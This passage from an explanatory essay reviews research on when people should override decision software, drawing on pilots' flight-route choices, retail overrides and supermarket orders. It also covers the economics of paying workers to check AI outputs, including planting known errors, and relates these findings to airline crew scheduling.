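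The second column of figures is more surprising, because pilots with the automatic version explored the most alternatives, so they weren't blindly accepting what was on the screen. Several of them worked out a western route but dropped it when they saw that the program predicted moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They noticed no other option and went back to the eastern route without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it grew. One of these pilots said afterwards that the western route was better. So did the sketching pilot who had drawn the eastern route unaided, choosing one leg at a time without comparing whole routes.

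Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. They traced the effect to what each version led pilots to look at, which was clearest in the first case. Nine of the ten pilots with each advice-giving version took the program's route, which passed close to a line of storms. Only two of the sketching pilots took it, and six flew farther from the storms. To draw the route, the sketching pilots had to zoom in on the point where the shorter path turned toward the storms, and there they began to wonder whether the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route usually looked at it on a national map, where it seemed fine.

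This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both routes were reasonable, so the first case shows that advice changes people's choices but not that it makes those choices worse. The researchers had expected advice to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they had themselves overlooked the uncertain forecast in this case and hadn't noticed that it would test their expectation.

Pilots without advice made other mistakes. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and burned 3% more fuel. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot went east around the entire storm system and burned 24% more fuel than the western route required. In the last case, which had few sensible routes, the version pilots used made no clear difference. There are far more possible crew schedules than routes for any of these flights,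 so an optimizer's advice probably influences crew scheduling more.

The researchers suggested that a program show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. Some airline recovery tools now similarly offer ranked options. Layton and colleagues warned that people might still fixate on the options shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

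### Dispatchers, and experiments from 2025

The same team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) analyzed both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* and found that a suggestion shown while people are still working out the problem can change how they understand the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. Asking a person to make the final decision is therefore a weaker safeguard if that person sees the computer's answer first.

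These results are about 30 years old. The program's flaw can be fixed, since software can attach probabilities to a forecast, but a newer program may leave out something else. The pilots in the experiment also had only one flight to think about. In *Managing variability*, by contrast, Munro and Mogford observed dispatchers at three US airlines who planned fuel while doing other planning and monitoring tasks, and often had to stop in the middle.

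Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of Flyways, a program that suggests better routes, in mid-2020. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to Aerospace America. The airline then bought a license for several years, so it evidently thought the accepted suggestions were valuable. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether dispatchers were right to reject the rest. Some may have known about a problem on the proposed route, while others may have been too busy to look at a change that would save a few minutes.

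More recent experiments also find that people can use advice too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, reports that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information rather than because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The study found it best to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the others to people, who would also see its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

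A similar division of labor in scheduling would need a reliable measure of the software's confidence. A solver's own score isn't enough, because a Southwest crew plan in December 2022 could have scored perfectly even if it relied on pilots who were in another city.

Being watched can also change how much people rely on software. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Good feedback from an evaluator could win them a contract extension. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less and did worse work. Amazon's plan to track overrides might push its managers in the opposite direction, because rejecting the software would be the embarrassing choice there. In either case, the record would partly reflect what employees think their bosses want to see.

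### Car parts that a program wanted to remove

Saravanan Kesavan, who also worked on the Gap experiment, and Tarun Kushwaha tested overrides at a car parts retailer. The retailer's program used local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history to flag slow-selling products for removal from stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the removals. The researchers had the company keep the products the buyers wanted to save in some stores and remove them from a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

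Stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable than stores that followed the program. But the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23% for products that were new and still growing. The program did better on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

The researchers attribute the result for growing products to the buyers' private information. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealer, who gets them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows which new parts are wearing out before an independent retailer has sold many. Buyers talk to these suppliers regularly, while the program had only a short sales history to work from.

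Suppose, for illustration, that growing products bring in 10% of the retailer's profit when the program decides everything. The buyers' 23% improvement there adds 2.3% to total profit, so their other overrides must reduce it by about 8.1% to produce the overall loss of 5.77%. Allowing overrides only on growing products would keep the 2.3% gain and avoid the 8.1% loss, while banning all overrides would give up the gain.

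Another study of a car parts retailer suggests that people aren't very good at choosing which recommendations to change. The retailer's model recommends which of nearly half a million parts each store should stock, and an average store has room for about 25,000. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an FM Magazine article by four accounting researchers, reports that managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations in one product category. The researchers estimate that managers made the right decision 53% of the time, overrode the model when they shouldn't have 38% of the time, and failed to correct it about 10% of the time.

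By these percentages, only about one override in five was right. The managers corrected roughly half of the model's mistakes but also changed nearly half of its good recommendations. Following the model every time would have been right in about 80% of cases. These figures depend on the researchers' estimates of which decisions were right, because the retailer didn't run an experiment.

The article emphasizes that managers' judgment helped with new products and with products whose demand was volatile. Managers overrode only slightly more often for these products. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to about 50%. So the managers may have had useful knowledge about new parts without being much more selective about when to override.

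Pressure from store owners made the overrides worse. Some of the stores belonged to independent owners, who were careful with cash and suspected the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model equally often for independent and company-owned stores. But 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced the recommended stock, compared with 7% for company-owned stores, and these cuts often removed parts that would probably have sold. The researchers suggest selling to the independent stores on consignment, so that owners don't lose money on unsold parts.

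### Supermarket orders and packing boxes

Supermarket managers seem to have done better. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain, where a program recommended what to order each day. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The researchers explain that managers may depart from such advice because their incentives differ from the program's goal of minimizing cost, or because they think the program is missing something. They conclude that these managers added value by considering factors the program ignored.

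A program that counts only the cost of holding stock penalizes early orders, but that cost can be tiny. If holding a product for a year costs 20% of its value, holding $500 of goods for three extra days costs 82 cents. Moving the delivery from Saturday to Wednesday may free an employee for 15 minutes when the store is full of customers, which is worth several dollars in wages alone. The override repeats every week for the same reason, so the chain could add that reason to the program. The study covered only five stores and did not randomize the changes, so it is weaker evidence than the car parts experiment.

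Warehouse packers also don't always use the box that software prescribes, and Sun and colleagues (2022) found that software which predicted these departures improved the results. For example, a packer might spend a minute trying to fit an order into a tight box, then give up and fetch a larger one. Software that predicts this can prescribe the larger box at the start, which wastes some cardboard but saves the minute and removes the need for an override.

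### When an override is likely to help

An old product and a new one can give opposite results even if the same manager treats them alike. Suppose a manager's own sales forecasts are typically off by 20 units and the program's errors are unrelated to the manager's. If the program's typical error is $s$ and the final forecast puts a share $w$ of the weight on the program, the typical error of the result is

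$$\sqrt{w^2s^2+(1-w)^2\,20^2}.$$

Now suppose the manager always splits the difference, so $w$ is one half. The best weights would be 80% on the program for the old product and 20% for the new one:

| Product | Program alone | Splitting the difference | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with a long sales history | 10 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| New, with little history | 40 | 22.4 | 17.9 |

Averaging the two forecasts nearly halves the error for the new product. For the old one, it is worse than ignoring the manager, even though the manager knows something useful. Equal weights make sense only if the two forecasts are equally good, so the manager who uses them here is overconfident, the same problem that Agarwal and colleagues found. This may partly explain why the car parts buyers did so well with growing products and so badly with the rest.

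In this calculation, volatile demand increases the weight given to the manager's forecast only if it makes the program's forecast worse by a larger amount. If a heat wave is coming, last month's sales are a poor guide to demand, so the opinion of a manager who has seen the weather forecast should count for more. If sales vary randomly, both forecasts get worse and the manager has no advantage.

Pressure causes a different kind of harm because it pushes errors in one direction. If store owners persuade the manager to forecast 30 units too few every time, averaging the manager's forecast with the computer's raises the typical error for the old product from 11.2 to 18.7. Amazon's warehouse managers may have a similar bias toward keeping too many workers, since some wanted to protect their own area's productivity.

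### From car parts to crew schedules

A buyer for a car parts store can judge most parts separately, so 20 possible changes require 20 judgments. A wrong decision about one part mostly affects that part, although keeping a slow seller leaves less room for something better. Changes to a crew schedule affect one another, so a planner considering 20 of them has 1,048,576 different plans to choose from. Picking the changes that look best individually may produce a bad or illegal combination.

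Schedulers who change a solver's plan one line at a time probably do worse than one would expect from the car parts results. A buyer who misjudged a mature product could see its sales history, but a scheduler looking at one line of the toy airline's plan can't see how a change would harm the others.

Private information is still valuable in crew scheduling. A planner may hear that a captain is sick before the software is updated. Planners may also have knowledge that their software lacks after a major change, such as a new crew base or rest rule. IndiGo had little data on flying under its new night limits when it made its winter plan, so an experienced planner's doubts about the number of reserves deserved more weight than in an ordinary year.

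The effect of one change on the rest of a plan matters most when deciding how planners should use what they know. They can give the information to the solver and let it rebuild the plan, or they can edit the finished plan themselves. Profits rose in the experiment where merchants could adjust an inventory program's forecasts, whereas the car parts buyers lowered profits by vetoing finished recommendations. The two experiments involved different decisions, so the contrast doesn't prove that changing inputs is better. Changing inputs has a further advantage in crew scheduling, though, because the solver can rearrange the other crews once a scheduler enters the captain's absence. A scheduler who has to fill the seat by hand in ten minutes will usually take the nearest reserve. But rebuilding the plan requires up-to-date records and enough time, which Southwest's schedulers lacked by Christmas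 2022.

Crew-scheduling software could also learn to anticipate controllers' changes, as in the packing study. If controllers at one airport always reject 25-minute connections, the software could learn to allow 35 minutes. This would help if the walk between gates really takes too long. But if controllers reject the toy airline's six-hour wait because it looks silly, the software will learn to propose the plan that costs 11 instead of the one that costs 10. Engineers need to ask controllers why they change plans before training software to anticipate those changes.

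An airline would also find it hard to copy the car parts experiment. The retailer could apply a buyer's veto at a store in Ohio and ignore the same veto at one in Texas, and the two stores hardly affected each other. If an airline ignored half of its schedulers' changes on a given day, the remaining changes might no longer fit together. It would have to compare whole days or separate crew bases, and even then a crew stranded by a bad plan on Tuesday would distort Wednesday's results.

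### Incentives to check a system that is usually right

When a program is nearly always right, checking its work seldom brings any visible benefit. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how this affected 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 resumes, some with better AI recommendations than others. The study found that recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately, spent less time on each resume, and more often picked the candidate the AI recommended. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, so experience alone doesn't seem to protect people from it.

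This can happen even when everybody behaves sensibly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose how much to delegate and how carefully to check, and who redo the task themselves if they find an error. For example, a planner working alone might get 90% of tasks right and a program 85%. If the planner delegates everything and notices half of the program's errors, about 92% of tasks end up right. If the planner notices only a fifth of the errors, the figure is about 88%, which is worse than working without the program. The planner may still prefer to delegate everything and check carelessly because it saves so much effort, while the employer bears most of the loss.

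Employers could pay people to check, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets more expensive as the software improves. They call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose the software is wrong with probability $p$, a check costs the worker $c$ in time and attention, and a check always finds the error. If the employer pays a bonus $R$ for each correct result, a check raises the worker's expected pay by $pR$. The worker will therefore check only if

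$$R \ge \frac{c}{p}.$$

If a check costs the worker the equivalent of $1, the bonus must be at least $20 when the software is wrong 5% of the time and at least $1,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. In the second case, the employer has to pay the bonus for nearly every plan because nearly every plan is correct.

The benefit of checking shrinks at the same time. If a bad plan costs the employer $H$, a check saves $pH$ on average, so a bonus on top of normal pay is worthwhile only if $H$ exceeds $c/p^2$. That threshold is $400 when the software is wrong 5% of the time and $1 million when it is wrong once in a thousand times. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer might respond by delaying the software, accepting its occasional failures or even preferring a less reliable version that keeps people alert. The article also recommends software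 that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so people know which tasks to check.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that even more elaborate bonuses must grow without limit as errors become rarer. Their result covers any payment that rises with the number of correct results and depends on nothing else about the worker's performance, including payments that use random spot checks or agreement with other workers. For workers who don't mind risk, though, the minimum payment the paper derives grows only with $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the error rate. That minimum rises about 2.3-fold when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, while the simple bonus rises 50-fold, so a more elaborate bonus might be much cheaper.

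The proof also assumes that payments are never negative, so the employer can't impose a fine. In practice, the fear of losing a job can work like one. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is bad, and a controller who approves a bad plan would lose a job worth $50,000. The expected loss from approving a plan without checking it is $5, so the controller has good reason to do a check that takes $1 worth of effort. But if several people approve the plan and each has only a 1% chance of taking the blame, each person's expected loss falls to five cents.

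The paradox probably matters little for a controller who rejects half of a program's proposals, because that controller keeps finding reasons to check them. It fits Comair's crew system better, because the program had worked for 18 years and nobody had much to gain by asking what would happen if it stopped.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer makes the software's answer wrong in a small share of tasks, $\rho$, for which it already knows the right answer, and pays a bonus $b$ to workers who correct it. In the example where checking costs the worker $1, the worker has enough reason to check if $\rho b$ is at least $1. With planted errors in 2% of tasks, a $50 bonus is enough, and the average bonus payment is $1 per task however rare real errors become. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or workers will learn to recognize them. Employers can make them by altering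 a correct answer or reusing the software's past mistakes.

An airline could do this with crew plans if it removed every planted error before the plan took effect. The errors might include a captain listed in the wrong city or a crew with too little rest. Planting them in practice sessions would be safer, although schedulers who know they are practicing may check more carefully than usual. The method works only for errors that somebody can think of and that a person can find, so it could not keep schedulers alert to a hidden limit like the one in Comair's program.
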